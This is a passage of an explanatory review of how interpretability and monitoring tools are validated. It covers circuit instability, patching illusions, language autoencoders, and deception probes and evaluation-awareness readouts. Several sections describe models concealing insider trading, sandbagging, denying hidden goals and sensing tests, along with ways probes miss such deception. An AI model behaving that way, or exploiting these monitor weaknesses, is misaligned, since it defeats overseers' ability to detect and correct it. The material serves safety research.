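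Circuit discovery, in which an algorithm searches for the small part of a network (the "circuit") responsible for a task, has similar problems. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one algorithm found substantially different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined components within a layer. Another algorithm's results depended on which people's names appeared in the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of one method reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

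A single published circuit is one of several that a careful researcher could have reported, though these circuits are more than noise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices of method and found an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Better algorithms may make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes one whose circuits are at least as stable as those of a popular earlier method when researchers draw new prompts.

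Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, studied models that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. They applied five attribution methods to three such models, for five proteins that help to switch genes on and off. Each method ranks the positions in the DNA by importance. The average rank correlation between two methods was never above 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly negative. The methods agreed more on the 20 most important positions, where the pair that agreed most shared about 13, an overlap of 0.494 on a scale from 0 to 1.

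Unlike most interpretability researchers, Zhou and colleagues had experimental records of where each protein binds, so they could check whether the highlighted positions covered the known site. On one model, every method did reasonably well for CTCF, which has a long, distinctive binding site; the median overlap was above 0.5. For MAX, which the researchers also chose as an easy case, medians were only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, most explanations missed the site almost completely.

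The explanations may still have described the model accurately. SP1 tends to bind in DNA rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T. A model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters and ignore the site itself, in which case a map that leaves out the site would be accurate. Zhou and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked positions and found that the predictions for SP1 and TBP barely changed. They conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drove those predictions. But if the predictions depended on the whole stretch of DNA, no short list of positions could have captured what drove them. Either way, the maps would mislead a biologist who used them to look for binding sites.

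Published work would seldom reveal that a tool fails to measure what it claims. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that applied interpretability methods, and checked 100 of them by hand. They found that 86% of the studies used only one method and that most reported between one and three successes. Nearly half validated their explanations by visual inspection, and under 3% ran laboratory experiments.

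### Interventions on the model

Researchers test an explanation causally by changing the component it describes and measuring the effect on the output. One way to do this is activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation from this run, then insert it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. In a related technique, ablation, researchers overwrite a component to remove its contribution.

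These tests are stronger than correlation, but the results depend on what researchers put in place of the original activation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right name survives:

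faithfulness = 100% × (score for Mary − score for John, circuit only) / (score for Mary − score for John, full model)

The circuit's discoverers replaced the activations outside it with averages over similar prompts and got a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices, such as using activations from a single different prompt or cutting individual connections between components. Some of these gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, and a score below 0% would mean that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Scores also varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so a good average could hide many prompts on which the circuit didn't behave like the model.

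This is partly because different ablations test different claims. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average from similar prompts keeps that information and removes only what varies between the prompts. Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on tiny networks compiled from known programs. Earlier work had reported that three circuit-finding algorithms did not fully recover the correct circuits. But the correct circuits had been defined using zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report which ablation they used.

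In the deletion test of an attribution map, researchers replace the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. A weakness of the test is that its results can depend on what replaces the pixels. Picard and colleagues ran it on more than 15 attribution methods with a range of replacements, including black pixels, average colours and random noise, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

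They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*. Setting pixel *i* to zero removes *wᵢxᵢ* from the output, so the best map ranks pixels by *wᵢxᵢ*. Adding random noise with mean ½ to the pixel changes the output by *wᵢ*/2 on average, so the best map ranks pixels by *wᵢ* alone. A bright pixel with a small weight may come first on one list and last on the other. Both lists are correct, but a developer who reports results for only one replacement can make a favoured method look best.

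Makelov and colleagues found a more troubling problem with patching only one direction within a component's activations. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The output is always *x* and comes only from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

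Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 3, which gives (3, 0, 3), but only along the diagonal direction that combines the first two values equally. The difference between the runs along that diagonal is (1, 1, 0), so the patched values are (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the run on 3. The patch produces this output by using a difference in the first value, which the network ignores, to switch on a pathway through the second, which the network never uses. The researcher could wrongly conclude from the matching output that the diagonal carries the signal.

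The same thing can happen in a real model. In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one layer of GPT-2 to change the model's answer. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction elsewhere in the network, where earlier work suggested that the model does pass on the names' positions, and that direction kept almost all of its effect. The check can therefore separate a sound result from an illusory one, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues have disputed how common the illusion is in practice.

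In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the first diagonal raises the output by 2, patching the opposite diagonal lowers it by 2, and patching the third value raises it by 2, so the total is 2.

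Training can exploit this cancellation, because the usual objective for learning a direction rewards ever larger effects. In a small Qwen model tested on film reviews, it produced a direction that moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. They recommend using the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference, which takes little compute because it requires no training.

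An intervention can also put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens across a wide range of methods, and some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

### Readouts in words

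The text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces is easy to read but hard to score. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the activation *ĥ* that the second model rebuilds from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here E is the average over many activations, and *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs typically began at 0.3 to 0.4, after initial training on summaries that another language model wrote, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

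A high FVE means that the text contains enough information to approximately identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such a text can still describe the activation wrongly. The two models in an NLA train together, so they could develop a private code in which word order or punctuation carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. This is a real risk, because in some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while FVE went up.

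Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, all of which should preserve meaning. If the models relied on exact wording or order, FVE should have dropped sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences did reduce FVE substantially, but condensing also removes real information.

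This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but it cannot rule out a code in the claims themselves, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false. If the second model had learned that a mention of a particular king meant "text about this dynasty", the mention would help reconstruction whether or not the king appeared in the text. Some results fit this possibility. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Deleting a true claim hurt more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

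*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers reversed individual claims in explanations from an NLA for an open Qwen model. The paper concludes that the NLA passes the reconstruction test by conveying the gist.

Researchers can count false claims about the input by comparing them with the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as FVE rose. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise users to look for repeated themes.

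The flat rate may not hold for other NLAs. Chen (2026) ran experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported details became more common under the standard training method. Chen proposes a different objective that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report changes that reduce false claims. For now, a developer who trains an NLA has to measure its error rate instead of assuming that a published one applies.

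These counts only cover claims about the input. Claims about the model itself, such as that it is planning a rhyme or suspects a test, can't be checked against a text, but intervening on the model can sometimes test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit references to mouse ones. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This supports the claim about planning in that couplet, although some of the altered lines were incoherent and the edited explanation contained the word "mouse".

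If a tool passes checks like these, there is some reason to trust its readout as a measurement for the kind of model and input tested. Passing doesn't show that the tool is useful in practice. For example, both of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared most closely had a feature for percent signs, with labels that scored 0.95 and 0.97. The feature is repeatable and easy to interpret, but a simple text search can find percent signs without it.

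## Tests of whether a readout tracks the behaviour that matters

A tool can describe activations accurately and still be poor at identifying the answers or models that someone is worried about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev, who developed NLAs independently of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Explanations from Chalnev's NLAs were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. More training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that had silently made something up, and found that scores on every task rose early in training but extended training could lower some of them.

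Researchers therefore have to test clinical validity separately, on the kind of cases the tool will be used on. For a monitor on a chat model, those cases are everyday traffic, most of which is harmless.

### Base rates and predictive value

Sensitivity (the share of bad cases flagged) and specificity (the share of good cases left alone) don't tell a reviewer how likely it is that a flagged case is bad. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate *p*, the share of all cases that are bad:

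PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000. In a million conversations, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, so reviewers read about 112 flagged conversations for each deceptive one.

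On a test set in which half the conversations are deceptive, the same detector would have a PPV of 98.9%. Making it more sensitive would hardly help in real use, since even perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 1.0%. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would bring the PPV to 47%, but that specificity is hard to demonstrate. Even with no false alarms, a developer would need to test about 30,000 honest conversations to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.01%. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that dataset sizes in research on deceptive models are often in the low hundreds.

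A detector with a PPV of 0.9% can still be a reasonable first filter if the developer can run a second check on everything it flags, because a flagged conversation is about 89 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random.

### Easy test sets

Most studies of detectors report a different number, the AUROC. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the alert threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor sensitivity at the very low false-positive rates that a monitor needs.

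The AUROC also depends on how different the good and bad cases are. If the bad cases are blatant lies and the good cases are recipes, a detector only has to tell the topics apart. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested on others, such as history, with 12 facts for each. The probe transferred almost perfectly, but the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Everyday traffic contains harder cases, including fiction, jokes, honest mistakes and conversations about lying, where false alarms are most likely.

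### Deception probes in new settings

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, built the best-known deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The Apollo team told the model to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same simple fact in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. They left out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction and could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

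The researchers then tested the probe on much richer scenarios. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96, which is impressive given that it was trained on one-line facts. Some of the comparisons were easy, though. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the probe had to separate deceptive responses not only from honest ones but also from transcripts unrelated to deception.

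With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. Correcting it reduced sensitivity to 73.2%. For a monitor, this drop matters less than it seems. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, false alarms far outnumber correct flags either way, and the correction lowers the share of flagged responses that are deceptive from 0.95% to 0.73%. It matters more whether the false-positive rate stays at 1% on honest text that resembles deception.

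Natarajan and colleagues found that such probes often do badly in new settings. They used the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on one where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Readers who saw only those scores would badly overestimate how well a monitor would detect deception its developers had not foreseen.

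Part of the drop may come from the smaller model, since Cooney and colleagues found that detectors of prompted lies tend to work better on more capable models. The wording of the training instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Probes matched to each test set this way averaged 0.797, but they chose the matches after seeing the results.

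In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why transfer fails. Their probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on role-played deception, scored 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging itself. They broke the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a few on which a probe would transfer. About 14 directions were enough to come close to 0.869. The role-play data therefore contained a usable signal, but the original probe had relied on other features of those examples.

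The search used labelled examples of sandbagging, which a developer watching for a new behaviour wouldn't have. When a language model chose the directions without seeing any labelled examples, it recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement on sandbagging, but 78% on one of the insider-trading sets.

### What the probes respond to

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's deception probes on text that was false but not deceptive. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses in which the model was being sarcastic, playing a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or reciting an actor's line, but fewer than 36% of those in which it translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other flagged 4%.

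These rates come from stress tests, so they don't apply to ordinary use. But even a small amount of such text could matter. If 2% of conversations were role-play, and a probe wrongly flagged 90% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate would be 2.8%.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. However, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one of Goldowsky-Dill's probes fell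 from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, trained on role-play, fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

Another test required the model to answer in square brackets, but put the correct answer in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. The same two probes scored 0.170 and 0.393, so they tended to rate the wrong answer, which followed the instruction, as more truthful. They had apparently learned, in part, whether the model was following instructions. Similarly, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game.

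Better training data can fix known problems of this kind. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and their new probe scored 0.976 with the shared character prompts. Unknown confounders are harder to fix. On a Gemma model, one of the earlier probes passed all three of the team's tests for specific confounders but still scored 0.171 with shared prompts.

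The two studies label role-play in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood told in character as honest, because the model isn't trying to fool anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. A probe that flags a model for saying something false while playing a medieval peasant or physician is therefore wrong by the first definition and right by the second. A developer who fears a scheming model needs the first definition, and one who wants to stop misinformation may need the second, so the context of use has to include the definition that applies.

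### Uncertain labels

Even with an agreed definition, researchers may not know which examples meet it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be following a learned reflex. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha, so its false report to the boss may be part of the role. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this.

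Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain better labels by training 13 models to hide beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. One model used feminine forms when translating into French because it believed the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities. Median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that appeared there.

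A test set with verified labels contains only lies that some method can already detect. This selection is hard to avoid because researchers have to detect a lie somehow to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who trained more flexible probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the others. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one was telling the truth. The probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A reader could not have done this from the denials alone, and neither topic nor role-play explains the result.

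However, the test cases were fairly clear-cut, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials it had not flagged. The model's own probabilities of answering yes or no to a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" separated these cases about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

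Results also depended on which type of customer the prompt described. The researchers had trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe detected 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false-positive rate, when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% when the prompt identified the user as a free customer. The model may not have this goal with free customers, in which case it isn't lying to them, but an auditor who asked only as a free customer would wrongly clear it.

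The base rate for this kind of audit is the share of suspected goals that are real, which may be much higher than one in 10,000. If an auditor tested 100 possible goals and one was real, a probe with 94% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate would have a PPV of 32%, which is high enough to guide further investigation.

### Evaluation awareness without a reference standard

Unverbalised evaluation awareness is when a model internally represents that it is being tested without stating this in its output. Nobody can observe this directly, so there are no labels to compare a readout with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should raise or lower this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and checked whether the NLA readout changed as expected. Psychologists validate questionnaires for traits such as anxiety in much the same way.

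For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an NLA explanation for each token. A language model graded whether each explanation referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The first comparison was between 16 evaluations and real use. On ten of the evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing that the model suspected it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts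 from employees' use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Next, the researchers steered the model with a direction for evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

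All three results are in the same direction, so the NLA's mentions of tests are evidently not random. But each manipulation may have changed something other than the model's belief. The realistic rewrites, for example, also removed the usual benchmark format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated this problem with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from casual user requests, classified 94.5% of real requests as evaluations once they were rewritten in benchmark format, and classified none of the conversational test items as evaluations.

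Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the first error to 7.2% and raised the second figure to 100%. That probe may have learned to recognise the datasets themselves, because the training and test examples came from the same ones. Still, the experiment used a control that the NLA study lacks, namely ordinary requests written like benchmark questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did include real requests that were harmful or tried to bypass safeguards, which resemble safety tests in subject.

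Recognising a benchmark is also different from believing that a test is under way. A student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that an exam has begun. Some explanations that counted as aware named the benchmark, with phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format".

The steering result could have a simpler explanation. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could have reported the added direction even if the model's belief had not changed. The results from three safety evaluations are more persuasive, because subtracting the direction also reduced how often the model's own output expressed suspicion.

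Another possibility is that the NLA, which contains a full language model, reaches its own conclusion by combining clues in an activation that Claude had not combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had asked Claude afterwards whether the transcript was a test, because the NLA receives one activation at a time, not the whole conversation. They also warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The method is better suited to comparing evaluations than to estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

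### The cost of the any-of-50 rule

When one flagged token out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, small error rates add up. If the method wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a transcript is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. That would bring the rate close to the 5% line even with no evaluation awareness. In practice, errors probably cluster within transcripts because nearby tokens share content, which would lower the figure.

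The check on the grader is too small to establish its error rate. Agreement on 97% of 186 explanations leaves about six disagreements. If the grader wrongly flagged even 3% of explanations independently, 78% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rates in real use rule out an error rate that high for ordinary conversations, and a rate below 1% on Claude.ai would imply fewer than about one false flag per 5,000 tokens. The Claude Code figure is much less precise, since two flagged transcripts out of 50 is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. The rates of 16% and 26% are well above the Claude.ai figure, but an evaluation just above 5% is hard to distinguish from noise.

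The rule can also miss real awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the suspicion took up a small part of a long response. If signs of awareness appear at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Requiring two flagged tokens would cut the hypothetical false-positive rate from 4.9% to 0.12%, but it would also cut the chance of detection from 39% to 9%.

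## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

To find out what an interpretability tool adds, researchers compare it with the best simpler methods on the same downstream task. For example, a lie detector that reads a model's activations adds little if asking the model a follow-up question works as well, and in tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the follow-up question worked nearly as well. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than a utility trial because it measures how well the methods perform, not how well people make decisions with them. But it is much cheaper to run, and people are unlikely to make better decisions with a tool that performs worse than a simpler method.

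### Fair fights and the SHIFT example

Marks grades demonstrations of a tool's usefulness by what the tool is compared with. In a "fair fight", the tool and the other methods have the same data and the same access to the model. In a "no holds barred" contest, the other methods can use anything an engineer could obtain, including newly collected data. A demonstration "in the wild" solves a problem that has come up in practice. Marks asks researchers only for fair fights, which already provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. That is a reasonable standard for research, but a developer choosing a tool needs the no-holds-barred result because they are free to use an easier option.

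Marks's own example is SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. The classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, and in its training examples profession and gender always go together. If every nurse is a woman and every professor a man, a classifier can score perfectly by learning gender alone, and it will then misjudge male nurses. SHIFT finds components of a language model's activations that seem to concern gender and switches them off while the classifier trains. The usual methods for removing a cue need examples in which gender and profession don't always go together, so they can't be fairly compared with SHIFT on this task. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with the only competing method they could think of, a concept bottleneck, which makes a classifier base its predictions on a set of named concepts.

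A much simpler method, found later, works about as well as SHIFT. It deletes the gendered words from the biographies and then trains an ordinary classifier. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Word deletion would obviously fail for many other cues, but SHIFT might fail for them too, and Marks wants to see a task on which deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. If any method were allowed, an engineer who collected or generated some biographies of male nurses would beat SHIFT anyway.

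A fair comparison needs the best existing baseline, which the researchers may not know of. Evidence that a tool outperforms baselines is therefore stronger once other people have tried hard to match its results with a simpler method and failed.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful intent in user requests, including those with a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to drop its safeguards). A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak got the model to comply.

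Sparsity was expected to help SAE probes work better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B can put weight on every number in the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this.

The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also made some harmful texts innocuous by changing the instruction, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test set of 3,850 examples came from different collections and used two jailbreaks and two innocuous instructions that the probes had not been trained on.

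The ordinary probe was close to perfect even on the unfamiliar data. Probes on a single SAE feature did worse. With five or more features, the SAE probes were also close to perfect on familiar data, but their performance fell more than the ordinary probe's on unfamiliar data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. Some of the loss came from the SAE's compression, since even a full probe did slightly worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals.

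The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The ordinary probe benefited from this too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. The researchers think they could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

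### SAE probes on 113 datasets

A single task may have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

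If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, SAEs will outperform other methods on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by simulating an engineer who doesn't know the test results. For each dataset, the engineer trains every available method, picks the one that scores best on separate validation data, and uses only that one on the test data. The researchers compared an engineer who had SAE probes among the options with one who didn't.

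With up to 1,024 training examples, the engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by chance. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by cutting the training set to as few as two examples or making one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. SAE probes also did not beat logistic regression on average when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.

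SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. In one, the task was to identify sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was correct for the text that the SAE's users would normally look at, but did not indicate that the feature would miss the French phrase.

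An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the baseline was too weak. Their own probes read only the last token of each text, and SAE probes of this kind beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they instead gave the SAE probes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as Bricken and colleagues had done, the win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading one token. The researchers then built a baseline that could also use the whole text:

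score = Σₜ αₜ (*xₜ·v*), with αₜ = exp(*xₜ·q*) / Σₛ exp(*xₛ·q*)

Here *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*. Training fits *v*, which measures the property of interest, and *q*, which determines how much weight each token receives. The SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% when this baseline was included. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from letting only the SAE probes use the whole text. The percentages come from a sample of the datasets, so each represents only a handful of wins, but a study that stopped at 19.6% would have had a publishable positive result.

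The claim that SAEs are good at exposing faults in data also needed correcting. One SAE feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical. By a vote of three language models, 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 were wrong. Logistic regression also found bad labels once the researchers thought to check. In another dataset, an SAE feature showed that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The ordinary probe showed the same pattern when the researchers looked at which tokens in other text activated it most strongly.

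On the grammar sentences with wrong labels, the SAE feature still agreed with the language models' votes considerably more often than logistic regression did. Part of this advantage is automatic, because any method that follows the original labels less closely will do better where those labels are wrong. On the corrected labels as a whole, the two methods were about equally accurate. SAEs are also convenient because labels for their features are often already online, and they can point to several separate problems, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single score.

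Results on other tasks have been mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs were worse than baselines at removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model, and another in which SAEs were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. Nanda and colleagues mention an SAE classifier that was better at spotting personal information, but worse when the data were only in English. A developer with one of these problems might reasonably try an SAE, but the successes are narrow.

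### AxBench and the reply

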